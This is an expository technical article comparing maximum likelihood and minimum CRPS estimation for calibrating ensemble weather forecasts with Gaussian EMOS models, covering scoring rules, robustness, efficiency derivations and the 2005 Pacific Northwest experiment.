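# Maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS estimation for calibrating ensemble forecasts

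## Ensemble forecasts and the two ways of fitting a correction

An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts for the same time and place. A weather centre produces it by running a numerical model of the atmosphere many times, with slightly different starting conditions or physics each time. The spread of the results gives a rough estimate of the forecast's uncertainty. Raw ensembles have systematic errors, so forecasters correct them statistically, using past forecasts and the observations that followed. This correction, called post-processing, often produces a predictive distribution, which is a full probability distribution for a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature rather than a set of separate values.

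To get a predictive distribution, a statistician picks a family of distributions (the normal distribution is standard for temperature) and estimates its parameters from past data. The two common methods are maximum likelihood estimation and minimum CRPS estimation. Maximum likelihood uses the parameter values that make the past observations most probable. Minimum CRPS uses the values that give the lowest average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a predictive distribution is from the observed value.

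### Why raw ensembles need correcting

The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) both began issuing ensembles routinely in 1992. The ECMWF's physics-based system, the IFS, now issues 51 forecasts four times a day, each reaching 15 days ahead.

Such ensembles are typically biased, because all the runs share the same model's errors and averaging does not remove a shared error. They are also usually underdispersed, meaning that the members lie closer to one another than to the truth. *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction* (2026) lists three possible causes of underdispersion: the runs may sample only part of the uncertainty in the starting conditions, they may share systematic errors, and they may represent the model's own uncertainty incompletely. In its storm-track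 data, the error of the American GEFS ensemble's mean position grew from 26 km at the start to 684 km after six days, while the spread of the members generally grew more slowly. Forecasts and observations also differ in scale, since a model forecasts for grid points and a thermometer measures at one spot.

The usual check of an ensemble's calibration is the rank histogram, which counts how often the observation falls in each slot left by the sorted members. A 50-member ensemble leaves 51 slots, 49 between neighbouring members and one at each end. If the observation behaves like one more member, it lands in every slot equally often, so the histogram is flat and the observation lies within the ensemble's range in 49 cases out of 51, or 96%. In *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed*, Baran and Lerch (2015) compared 83,220 one-day-ahead ECMWF ensemble forecasts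 of daily maximum wind speed with observations at 228 German stations between May 2010 and April 2011. The observation lay within the ensemble's range in only 43% of cases, and the histogram was strongly U-shaped, with the observations concentrated in the two end slots.

A U-shaped histogram does not prove that the members are too close together. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes a case where the histogram is U-shaped and the spread is smaller than the error, but the fault is that the members lie too far from the climatological mean on average. Widening that ensemble would be the wrong fix, so a good correction has to adjust the centre and the width together.

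Ensembles from machine-learned models can be underdispersed too. Since July 2025 the ECMWF has run a second ensemble, the AIFS, from a model trained on past weather data. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared its wind-speed forecasts with those of the IFS at 9,246 stations worldwide. Both raw ensembles were strongly underdispersed and had a worse mean CRPS than a climatological forecast built from the latest 50 observations. Post-processing improved both significantly and removed most of the gap between them. Some machine-learned ensembles are less underdispersed. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the ratio of spread to error for station temperatures ranged from 0.84 to 0.93, where 1 is ideal. However, *Xaurora* (2026), which describes another machine-learned system, reports that post-processing improved the CRPS for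 temperature by up to 15% at short lead times, where the raw forecasts were most underdispersed.

### The Gaussian EMOS model

The simplest widely used correction is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), also called nonhomogeneous regression. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed it in this form:

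Y ~ N(a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, c + dS²)

Here Y is the quantity to forecast, such as tomorrow's sea level pressure at one airport. X₁ to Xₘ are the forecasts of the m ensemble members, and S² is their variance. The first expression in the brackets is the mean of the predictive distribution. The constant a and the weights b₁ to bₘ remove bias and give more influence to the more useful members. The second expression is the variance, where c is a baseline that is always present and d sets how much the variance grows with S². Both c and d must be non-negative. If the ensemble's spread carries no information about its error, the fitted d is near zero and the variance is nearly constant.

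When the members are interchangeable, differing only by random perturbations, separate weights make no sense. The mean then becomes a + bX̄, with X̄ the ensemble mean, and the model has just four parameters. (Bayesian model averaging, the main rival, mixes one distribution for each member instead of issuing a single one.)

In one forecast from the 2005 study, five model runs gave pressures between 1003.7 and 1016.8 millibars at Hope Airport, British Columbia, two days ahead. For five members, that range is nominally a 66⅔% interval, since four of the six slots the members create lie inside it. The fitted values of c and d were 5.74 and zero, giving a standard deviation of about 2.4 millibars, and the EMOS interval at the same level was 1007.3 to 1011.9. The correction narrowed this forecast, as it did about 28% of the pressure forecasts, even though the ensemble was too narrow overall.

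The coefficients come from a rolling training period. Each day the forecaster fits the model to the most recent dates that have both a forecast and an observation, then applies it to the new ensemble. This assumes that the statistics of forecast error change only slowly. A short training window follows the seasons and changes in the weather model, while a long one gives steadier estimates. Gneiting and colleagues tried windows of 19 to 62 days for sea level pressure. Errors fell sharply up to about 30 days, stayed level until 45 and then rose slowly, and the team chose 40. Kocsis and Baran used 60 days, because 30 gave unstable fits for forecasts more than ten days ahead.

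### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 30% probability should occur 30% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. The accepted aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

The PIT (probability integral transform) histogram is the counterpart of the rank histogram for full distributions. It shows how the values F(y) are distributed over past cases, where F is the predictive distribution function for each case and y is the observation. Each value lies between 0 and 1. At Hope Airport it was 0.28, meaning that the forecast had put a 28% chance on a pressure at or below the one that occurred. Over many cases the values should spread evenly, making the histogram flat.

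*Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) illustrates the other shapes with 100,000 simulated observations from a standard normal distribution. Forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.75 give a U-shaped histogram, because too many observations fall in the forecasts' tails. Forecasts with a standard deviation of 2 give a hump in the middle, and forecasts with the right standard deviation but the wrong mean give a slope.

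A flat histogram is necessary for an ideal forecast but not sufficient. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulation. Every day the true distribution is N(μ, 1), with a new μ drawn from N(0, 1). One forecaster sees μ and issues N(μ, 1). Another ignores μ and issues N(0, 2) every day, where 2 is the variance. Both get a flat histogram, but the first forecaster is better, and only the sharpness of the forecasts reveals the difference.

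### Two scores for one forecast

A scoring rule reduces calibration and sharpness to a single number for each pair of forecast and observation. Scores here are penalties, so lower is better.

The log score, which meteorologists also call the ignorance score, is minus the logarithm of the predictive density f at the observation:

LogS(F, y) = −ln f(y)

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ this becomes

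LogS = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term grows with the width of the forecast. The second grows with the squared error, measured against that width.

The CRPS compares distribution functions instead of densities. It is the integrated squared difference between F and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observation:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For the normal distribution, integration by parts turns this into a closed form, that is, a formula in standard functions. With z = (y − μ)/σ,

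CRPS = σ { z [2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π }

where φ and Φ are the density and the distribution function of the standard normal.

If the forecast is N(10, 2²), with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 13 °C, then z = 1.5, φ(z) = 0.1295 and Φ(z) = 0.9332. The CRPS is 2 × (1.5 × 0.8664 + 0.2590 − 0.5642), or about 1.99. The density at 13 is 0.0648, which gives a log score of about 2.74.

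The CRPS has the same unit as the observation, so the 1.99 is in degrees. For a forecast that gives a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error. A forecast of "10 °C" alone would have scored 3, so stating the uncertainty lowered the score by about one degree. The log score can't be interpreted this way. Converting the same forecast to Fahrenheit multiplies the CRPS by 1.8, to 3.58, but adds the constant ln 1.8 to the log score, raising it to 3.32, so only differences between log scores are meaningful.

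### From a score to an estimate

Either score can be used to estimate the unknown coefficients, by finding the values that minimise its average over the training cases. With the CRPS, this is called minimum CRPS estimation. Gneiting and colleagues searched for the minimum with a standard numerical optimiser and warned that the result can depend on the starting values.

With the log score the procedure is maximum likelihood under another name. The likelihood of the training data is the product of the predictive densities at the observations, if the cases are independent:

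L = f₁(y₁) × f₂(y₂) × … × fₖ(yₖ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign and dividing by the number of cases k gives the mean log score. None of these steps moves the optimum, so the coefficients that maximise L are exactly those that minimise the mean log score.

Some penalties are unsuitable for fitting a correction, such as the squared error of the mean plus the predictive variance. This score penalizes both error and vagueness, but its expected value is lowest when the stated variance is zero, whatever the true distribution, so a fit based on it would produce forecasts with no uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss this case as an example of an improper score.

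A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The log score and the CRPS are both strictly proper (the CRPS for distributions with a finite mean). If the true distribution is G, forecasting F instead worsens the expected log score by ∫ g ln(g/f) dx, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where f and g are the densities of F and G. It worsens the expected CRPS by ∫ (F − G)² dx. Neither integral can be negative, and each is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

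The table gives expected scores when the true distribution is N(10, 2²).

| Forecast issued | Expected CRPS | Expected log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N(10, 1²), too narrow | 1.22 | 2.92 |
| N(10, 2²), the truth | 1.13 | 2.11 |
| N(10, 3²), too wide | 1.18 | 2.24 |
| N(12, 2²), biased | 1.67 | 2.61 |

Both columns have their minimum at the true parameters, which is why both methods recover them when the family is right. As the training data grow, the average score for each set of parameters converges to its expected value, which is lowest at the true set. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that the same argument applies to EMOS, where the distribution changes with each day's ensemble. For the family to be right, both the normal shape and the linear formulas for the mean and variance must be correct.

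The two columns rank the incorrect forecasts differently. The forecast that is too narrow has the worst log score of the four, while the biased forecast has the worst CRPS. Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution has the best expected score, but it does not determine how the others rank. So if the assumed family does not contain the true distribution, the two methods can choose different distributions however much data there is. With a 40-day window they will differ a little even when the family is correct, because the average scores have not yet converged to their expected values.

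### Where the two methods part

Four points are in dispute: robustness, efficiency, computability and extremes.

For a normal forecast, the log score grows with the square of the standardized error z, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to z, so a few very bad forecasts can pull a maximum likelihood fit much further than a minimum CRPS fit. Gneiting and colleagues preferred the CRPS because it is more robust. Maximum likelihood, however, makes better use of a limited training set when its assumptions hold. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, compared the methods and found minimum CRPS estimation more robust to a wrong distribution and maximum likelihood slightly more efficient with the right one.

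Which method is easier to compute depends on the distribution family. Maximum likelihood needs a density that a computer can evaluate, and most standard distributions have one. The CRPS is an integral, and *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2013) recommends minimum CRPS estimation as a robust alternative only where that integral has a closed form. With some other families, the likelihood is harder to compute.

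Extremes are the hardest case because data are scarcest where errors do the most harm. For peak wind gusts, *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) found the two sets of estimates less than two standard errors apart for every parameter. But the CRPS was less sensitive than the likelihood to the parameter that governs the tail, so it constrained the tail, the part of the distribution that matters most for warnings, less tightly. Waghmare and Ziegel add that, with either method, a forecast can come arbitrarily close to the best possible expected score and still have the wrong kind of tail.

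## The case for minimising the CRPS

Maximum likelihood minimises the log score on the training data, but a statistician can choose to minimise a different score. Gneiting and colleagues built their case on this, advising readers to "pick a scoring rule that is relevant to the problem at hand" and minimise that one. Theorists already knew the approach as minimum contrast estimation. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the 2005 study with the first use of a kernel score (one of a family of scores, including the CRPS, built from average distances between pairs of values) to fit a parametric distribution.

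The team preferred the CRPS for its robustness. When an observation falls far from the centre of a normal forecast, the CRPS is almost exactly the absolute error minus 0.56σ, so it grows linearly with the error rather than quadratically like the log score. They considered the log score too sensitive to outliers to be a good measure of forecast quality, and concluded that it was also a poor target for fitting.

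### How far one bad forecast can widen the fit

A fit settles where the derivative of the average score is zero, so the derivative for a single observation shows how hard that observation pulls on a parameter. For the standard deviation of a normal forecast the derivatives are

∂LogS/∂σ = (1 − z²)/σ

∂CRPS/∂σ = 2φ(z) − 1/√π

The closed form of the CRPS is σg(z), where z = (y − μ)/σ and g(z) = z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π. Because z depends on σ, the derivative with respect to σ is g(z) − z·g′(z). Two terms in g′(z) cancel, leaving g′(z) = 2Φ(z) − 1, so the derivative simplifies to 2φ(z) − 1/√π.

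A positive derivative means a wider forecast would score worse, so the observation pulls σ down. This pull is strongest for an observation at the exact centre, where the derivative is 1 for the log score and 0.234 for the CRPS when σ = 1. Observations far from the centre pull σ up. This upward pull has no limit under the log score but never exceeds 1/√π, or 0.564, under the CRPS. Because each fit balances only its own derivatives, a useful way to compare the scores is to count how many central observations it takes to cancel one distant one.

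| Distance from the centre (z) | Log score derivative | CRPS derivative | Central observations that cancel it, log score | Central observations that cancel it, CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −0.080 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −3 | −0.456 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | −8 | −0.555 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | −24 | −0.564 | 24 | 2.4 |
| 10 | −99 | −0.564 | 99 | 2.4 |

Under maximum likelihood, one observation at z = 5 pulls the spread up as hard as 24 central observations pull it down. Under the CRPS, the same observation offsets about 2.4 central ones, and no observation, however distant, can offset more than 1 + √2.

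When σ is the same for every case, maximum likelihood sets the average of z² to 1, and minimum CRPS sets the average of φ(z) to 1/(2√π), about 0.282. The maximum likelihood σ is therefore the root-mean-square error of the training forecasts. Since φ(z) is practically zero beyond z = 4, a forecast that missed by 40 standard deviations has practically the same effect on the average of φ(z) as one that missed by 4.

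Suppose that 99% of errors follow a standard normal distribution and the other 1% are misses of five standard deviations, half in each direction. Maximum likelihood gives σ = √(0.99 + 0.01 × 25), or 1.11, while minimum CRPS gives 1.02. The rare misses therefore widen every forecast by 11% under maximum likelihood and 2% under minimum CRPS.

The mean behaves in the same way. The derivative with respect to μ is −z/σ for the log score and 1 − 2Φ(z), which always lies between −1 and 1, for the CRPS. Under the CRPS, small errors therefore affect the estimated mean roughly in proportion to their size, as in least squares, while large errors have a nearly constant effect, as in a fit that minimises absolute error. This is a smooth version of the robust estimator that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, and Gneiting and colleagues described their method as a special case of his framework, M-estimation.

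The log score's sensitivity also affects the evaluation of raw ensembles, whose members sometimes agree closely by chance. If their standard deviation is 0.3 K and the temperature turns out 3 K from their mean, then z is 10, and a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and variance gets a log score of 49.7 and a CRPS of 2.8. With a standard deviation of 3 K, the scores would be 2.5 and 1.8. In the 2005 data, correcting the raw temperature ensemble with EMOS reduced the mean log score from 21.45 to 2.49 and the mean CRPS from 2.07 to 1.61.

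Two members of the team also tried a simpler correction on the 2005 pressure data. They centred a normal distribution on the ensemble mean and gave it r times the ensemble's standard deviation, using the same r for all 16,015 cases. The ensemble mean's root-mean-square error was 1.55 times the typical spread. The CRPS was best at r = 1.62. The log score was best at r = 2.41, because it heavily penalised cases where the spread had collapsed unless r was large. The 50% interval reached its nominal coverage at r = 1.78 and the 90% interval at r = 2.11, so both intervals were too narrow at the CRPS value and too wide at the log score value.

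### The 2005 experiment

Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann fitted a similar model to the ECMWF ensemble by maximum likelihood in 2004, but they reported no forecasts for dates outside the training data. Gneiting and colleagues fitted the same EMOS model by maximum likelihood and by minimum CRPS estimation, and compared the results on new dates. They used the University of Washington ensemble, five runs of the MM5 regional model that each took starting and boundary conditions from a different operational analysis or forecasting system. The ensemble ran on 102 days between January and June 2000, and the team matched its 48-hour forecasts to 16,015 observations of sea level pressure and 56,489 of surface temperature across the Pacific Northwest.

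For each day, they fitted a single set of coefficients for the whole region to the 40 most recent days with data. The test period contained 39 days between 24 April and 30 June. They measured the width of the forecasts by the central 66⅔% interval to match the range of the five members. Pressure is in millibars and temperature in kelvins.

| | Mean absolute error | Mean CRPS | Mean log score | Coverage of the 66⅔% interval | Average width |
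| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure, maximum likelihood | 1.969 | 1.394 | 2.327 | 68.1% | 4.92 |
| Pressure, minimum CRPS | 1.966 | 1.393 | 2.326 | 65.9% | 4.71 |
| Temperature, maximum likelihood | 2.241 | 1.615 | 2.490 | 72.7% | 5.92 |
| Temperature, minimum CRPS | 2.231 | 1.606 | 2.487 | 68.6% | 5.43 |

For temperature, the likelihood intervals were 9% wider than the CRPS intervals and contained six percentage points too many observations, compared with two points too many for the CRPS intervals. The gap was smaller for pressure, where the likelihood intervals contained 1.4 points too many and the CRPS intervals 0.8 points too few. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that minimum CRPS estimation clearly performed better. Their rule of thumb was that maximum likelihood tends to give overdispersed forecasts, with intervals that are too wide and a PIT histogram with a hump in the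 middle.

The mean scores hardly differ. The CRPS fit improved the CRPS for temperature by 0.6%, and its log score on the test data was also slightly better, even though maximum likelihood minimises that score on the training data. Small differences in score can accompany a visible difference in width, because every proper score is flat near its optimum. If the true distribution is normal, a forecast that is 9% too wide has an expected CRPS only 0.2% above the best possible. The average score alone therefore gives no reason to choose between the methods, but anyone relying on the stated probabilities would notice that intervals labelled 67% contain 73% of temperatures.

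In the invented example with 1% of large misses, the likelihood fit is also 9% wider than the CRPS fit, and the 66⅔% intervals have similar coverage, at 71.1% for the likelihood fit and 67.0% for the CRPS fit. A small share of very poor forecasts would therefore be enough to produce a gap like the one in the temperature data, but this does not show that outliers caused it. Gebetsberger and colleagues later traced such gaps to a normal distribution whose tails are too light for the data.

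The evidence is limited to one region, one season and one small ensemble. Pressure errors at neighbouring stations are strongly correlated, so the 39 days contain far less information than the same number of independent observations would, and the team did not report standard errors for the differences. The team had also chosen the 40-day window by comparing pressure forecasts, fitted by minimum CRPS, on the same 39 days. A different window might have suited maximum likelihood better. The pressure result is too small to be convincing by itself, but the temperature result is larger and in the direction expected from the derivatives.

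### The fitting algorithm

Because the normal distribution has a closed-form CRPS, the average over k training cases is an explicit function of the coefficients:

(1/k) Σ σᵢ { Zᵢ[2Φ(Zᵢ) − 1] + 2φ(Zᵢ) − 1/√π }

Here σᵢ = √(c + dSᵢ²) is the predictive standard deviation for case i, and Zᵢ is the observation minus the predictive mean, divided by σᵢ. No formula gives the minimum directly, so Gneiting and colleagues searched for it with the Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno (BFGS) algorithm in R. BFGS starts from a guess and calculates the function's slope at each step. It estimates the function's curvature from how the slope changes between steps, and uses that estimate to set the size of its next move.

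The variance coefficient c stayed positive without a constraint, but d is often close to zero, and an unconstrained search could make it negative. Gneiting and colleagues therefore set d = δ² and searched over δ, which can take any value. The slope with respect to δ is 2δ times the slope with respect to d, so it is zero at δ = 0, and a search that starts there will never move d away from zero. The search can also stop at a local minimum. They found that starting values taken from past experience usually worked well, but could not guarantee that the result was the best one overall.

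They also proposed a variant, EMOS⁺, that allows no negative weights. A negative weight implies that when one member forecasts a higher pressure, the corrected forecast should be lower, which is hard to interpret. Such weights usually arise when members nearly duplicate one another. In the training data for the Hope Airport forecast, the three members that started from analyses by the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with one another, and one of them got a weight of −0.16. EMOS⁺ sets negative weights to zero, recalculates the ensemble variance from the remaining members and refits the model. At Hope Airport, the refit gave another of the three a weight of −0.09, so that member was removed too, and the final forecast used three members with weights of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.25. Over the test period, EMOS and EMOS⁺ had almost identical scores.

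Using only the ensemble mean, without separate weights, made scores up to 7% worse, a much larger difference than that between the two estimation methods.

### One score for fitting and checking

Robustness was the main argument for minimising the CRPS. Another was that if forecasters judge their forecasts by the CRPS, minimising it directly optimises the score they care about. This argument holds only if the CRPS is the right measure for the user. Because the fit targets the CRPS, comparisons by CRPS alone are also slightly unfair to maximum likelihood. The coverage figures and log score in the 2005 experiment help correct for this, since the CRPS fit targeted neither.

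The CRPS also puts forecasts with and without stated uncertainty on one scale, because it equals the absolute error for a single value. An equivalent formula shows why:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast F. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the observation. The second gives credit for spread, and for a single-valued forecast it is zero, leaving the absolute error. In the temperature data, the best single run after bias correction had a mean absolute error of 2.31 K, and this is also its mean CRPS. It can be compared directly with the 1.61 K of the EMOS forecast. The log score has no counterpart to this, because a single value has no density.

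The formula also shows that the CRPS rewards a forecast for putting more probability close to the observation, a property Waghmare and Ziegel describe as sensitivity to distance. The log score depends only on the density at the observed value, so it gives no credit for probability just beside that value. The CRPS also does not need a density, which is useful for rainfall, where a forecast gives a positive probability to exactly zero.

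These arguments persuaded many meteorologists. Gebetsberger and colleagues list more than ten later post-processing studies that minimised the CRPS, although maximum likelihood had been the usual method in statistics. Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, called the CRPS a standard choice in meteorology and used it to fit both EMOS and neural networks to temperatures at German stations. They used maximum likelihood for one benchmark, a version of EMOS that selects among many predictors. For the standard EMOS fits they used the R package scoringRules, whose source file *Calculating scores for the normal distribution* includes the CRPS derivatives with respect to μ and σ. The 2005 method is still in use. *COBASE* (2025), which combines corrected forecasts for several variables or places, fits Gaussian EMOS by minimising the CRPS with BFGS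 over a rolling 30-day window, but it calculates the CRPS from an empirical formula instead of the closed form.

A later objection to the CRPS is that it gives more importance to observations with large uncertainty, because of the factor σ in front of its closed form. David Bolin and Jonas Wallin showed this in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019). If temperature errors have a standard deviation of 1 K on the coast and 4 K in a mountain valley, and both forecasts are 10% too wide, the expected CRPS worsens four times as much in the valley, while the expected log score worsens equally in both places. A minimum CRPS fit that pools the two will therefore give priority to the valley. Bolin and Wallin proposed a scaled CRPS that removes this imbalance and, like the original, needs no density.

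The problem can hardly have affected the 2005 pressure results, because the fitted d was mostly negligible and the predictive spread was almost the same for every case in a fit. It matters more when one fit covers stations with very different errors and its predictive variance reflects those differences.

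## The case for maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood was already in use for this kind of model when the CRPS method appeared. Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann (2003), in *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration of Medium Range Ensemble Temperature Forecasts*, developed their version for companies that trade weather derivatives, which are contracts that pay out according to the weather. (A journal published the work in 2004 under a different title.) Pricing a swap on future temperatures takes only their mean, but pricing an option takes the whole distribution. Their model was

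T ~ N(α + βm, (γ + δs)²)

where m is the ensemble mean and s the ensemble's standard deviation. Unlike Gaussian EMOS, it makes the standard deviation, not the variance, a linear function of the spread.

They fitted the model to one year of ECMWF forecasts of daily mean temperature at Heathrow Airport, with the seasonal cycle removed. The correction widened the ensemble by a factor of about 4 at the start of the forecast, 2 a day later and 1.2 at longer lead times. The ensemble's spread carried some information about the forecast error out to ten days, though barely by day ten. The correction also reduced the day-to-day variation in the uncertainty from 20–55% of its average to 5–20%.

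Jewson and colleagues left tests on new dates as further work, and their argument for maximum likelihood was theoretical. They argued that it is the standard way to fit parameters in statistics and that, for most models, it gives the most accurate estimates possible. Maximum likelihood also continues an older practice, because if δ is zero, the spread is constant and the method gives the same α and β as the least-squares regression that forecasters already used to correct the ensemble mean.

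### Why no other score does better in large samples

Suppose the family is right and regular. Regular means that the density varies smoothly with the parameters, the range of possible outcomes does not depend on them, and their true values do not lie on the edge of the allowed range. For a single parameter θ, the Fisher information I is the average of (∂ ln f/∂θ)², which measures how much information one observation provides about θ. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator from n independent observations can have a variance below 1/(nI). Maximum likelihood is the most accurate method in the sense that it reaches this bound as n grows.

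Gebetsberger and colleagues apply this to EMOS. If the model is correct, both methods are consistent, meaning their estimates converge to the true coefficients, and both have approximately normal errors in large samples. Gebetsberger and colleagues credit Yuen and Stoev (2014) with the proof for the CRPS. Only maximum likelihood also has the smallest possible variance.

The size of the gap follows from the derivatives of the two scores. Let ψ be the derivative of the chosen score with respect to θ for one observation. The estimate is the value of θ at which the ψ values add up to zero. Near the true value, the sum has a random error with variance nB, where B is the variance of ψ, and it changes with θ at a rate nA, where A is the average derivative of ψ. The estimate therefore has a variance of about

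B / (nA²)

Because ψ averages zero at the true parameter, whatever that parameter is, A also equals the average of ψu, where u is the derivative of the log score. For the log score, ψ = u, so A and B both equal I, which gives the Cramér–Rao bound. For any other score, the efficiency (the smallest possible variance divided by the estimator's variance) is the squared correlation between ψ and u, which equals 1 only if ψ is proportional to u.

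### The cost for a normal sample

For a normal distribution, the CRPS derivative with respect to the mean is 1 − 2Φ(z). If the model is right, Φ(z) is uniform between 0 and 1, so B = 4 × 1/12 = 1/3. Differentiating again gives 2φ(z)/σ, and the average of φ(z) is 1/(2√π), so A = 1/(σ√π). The variance of the estimated mean is therefore

(1/3) × πσ²/n = (π/3) σ²/n

Maximum likelihood uses the sample mean, with variance σ²/n. The CRPS estimate has an efficiency of 3/π, or 0.955.

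For the standard deviation, the derivative is 2φ(z) − 1/√π. The average of φ(z)² is 1/(2π√3), which gives

B = 4 [1/(2π√3) − 1/(4π)] = (2/√3 − 1)/π

The second derivative is 2z²φ(z)/σ, with average A = 1/(2σ√π). The variance is

4 (2/√3 − 1) σ²/n ≈ 0.619 σ²/n

against σ²/(2n) for maximum likelihood, an efficiency of 0.81. This is the price of robustness. The CRPS derivative hardly distinguishes an observation at z = 3 from one at z = 4, but if the data really are normal, the distance of the outlying observations says a good deal about σ.

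A simulation by Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018) supports this. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, the paper on the scoringRules package for R, they drew 1,000 samples of 500 values from N(−1, 2²) and estimated the mean and standard deviation by both methods. Box plots of the errors looked very similar, but the maximum likelihood estimates of the standard deviation varied slightly less. The formulas give the following standard errors for that experiment.

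| | Maximum likelihood | Minimum CRPS | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.0894 | 0.0915 | 1.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0632 | 0.0704 | 1.11 |

In a box plot, the 2% difference for the mean would be invisible and the 11% difference for the standard deviation would be barely visible. This is consistent with the slight advantage that Gebetsberger and colleagues found.

An efficiency of 0.81 means that a CRPS fit to 40 independent cases estimates σ about as precisely as a likelihood fit to 32.

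The loss also weakens one argument for minimum CRPS estimation, that forecasters should fit by the score they care about. If the distributional family is correct, small errors in μ and σ worsen the expected CRPS of new forecasts by an amount that depends on the variances of the two estimates. Both variances are smaller under maximum likelihood, so its forecasts also have the better expected CRPS. After a fit to n cases, the expected CRPS exceeds its best possible value by about 0.353σ/n for maximum likelihood and 0.383σ/n for minimum CRPS. With n = 40, these excesses are 1.6% and 1.7% of the best possible value, a difference that no forecaster would notice.

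### Unequal spreads cost more

These figures assume the same σ for every case. EMOS lets σ vary, and the imbalance between the coast and the mountain valley then makes minimum CRPS estimation less efficient. Suppose half the forecasts are for the coast (σ = 1 K) and half for the valley (σ = 4 K), all of them share a common bias, and both spreads are known. The best estimate of the bias weights each error by 1/σ², as maximum likelihood does, so a valley case counts a sixteenth as much as a coastal one. Under the CRPS, each case contributes 1 − 2Φ(z) to the gradient, which for small errors is proportional to the error divided by σ. A valley case then counts a quarter as much as a coastal one instead of a sixteenth.

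The variance of the maximum likelihood estimate is 1/(n × the average of 1/σ²), or 1.88/n. For the CRPS estimate, B is still 1/3, but A is now (the average of 1/σ)/√π, so the variance is (π/3)/(n × 0.625²), or 2.68/n. The efficiency of the CRPS estimate falls from 0.955 to 0.70.

A similar calculation applies when the fit estimates a single factor that multiplies every ensemble's spread. The table shows the efficiency of the CRPS fit in both problems when half the cases have each spread.

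| Larger spread ÷ smaller spread | Efficiency for a common bias | Efficiency for a common spread factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin define a score as locally scale invariant if a small error in the forecast, measured relative to the forecast's spread, is penalized equally at every spread. The log score has this property and the CRPS does not. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) gives extreme rainfall at different locations as an example where the CRPS can lead to wrong conclusions because it lacks this property.

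Written as a penalty, Bolin and Wallin's scaled CRPS is

SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are again independent draws from F. Under a normal model, its efficiency is 0.955 for a common bias and 0.94 for a common spread factor, however unequal the spreads. It gives up some robustness in return. An observation five standard deviations from the centre offsets about 8 central observations in the estimate of σ, compared with 24 under the log score and 2.4 under the CRPS.

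The weighting matters more when the spread varies more among the forecasts in one fit. At Heathrow, the corrected spread varied by at most 20% of its average at any lead time. This lowers the efficiency of minimum CRPS estimation only to about 0.92 for a bias and 0.78 for a spread factor. A fit that pools coastal and mountain stations, and allows for their different spreads, loses far more efficiency.

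Correlation between cases reduces the advantage of maximum likelihood. Suppose 100 stations report each day and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3. If both methods treat the stations as independent, as EMOS fits usually do, and σ is the same everywhere, the efficiency of the CRPS rises to 0.99 for the mean and 0.96 for the standard deviation. Most of the uncertainty then comes from errors that the stations share, which affect both methods' estimates in nearly the same way. The efficiency argument is therefore strongest for fits to a single station, where data are scarce and the cases are closer to independent.

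### Standard errors, model choice and computation

A likelihood fit also provides an estimate of how uncertain its parameters are. The more sharply the log-likelihood curves at its maximum, the more precisely the data determine the parameter, and the inverse of the curvature estimates the variance of the parameter estimate. Jewson and colleagues used this to put 95% confidence intervals around their coefficients at each lead time. Once the interval for β includes zero, the ensemble mean no longer contains detectable information, and the same is true of the spread once the interval for δ includes zero. The intervals therefore give a direct estimate of how many days ahead the mean and the spread are each useful.

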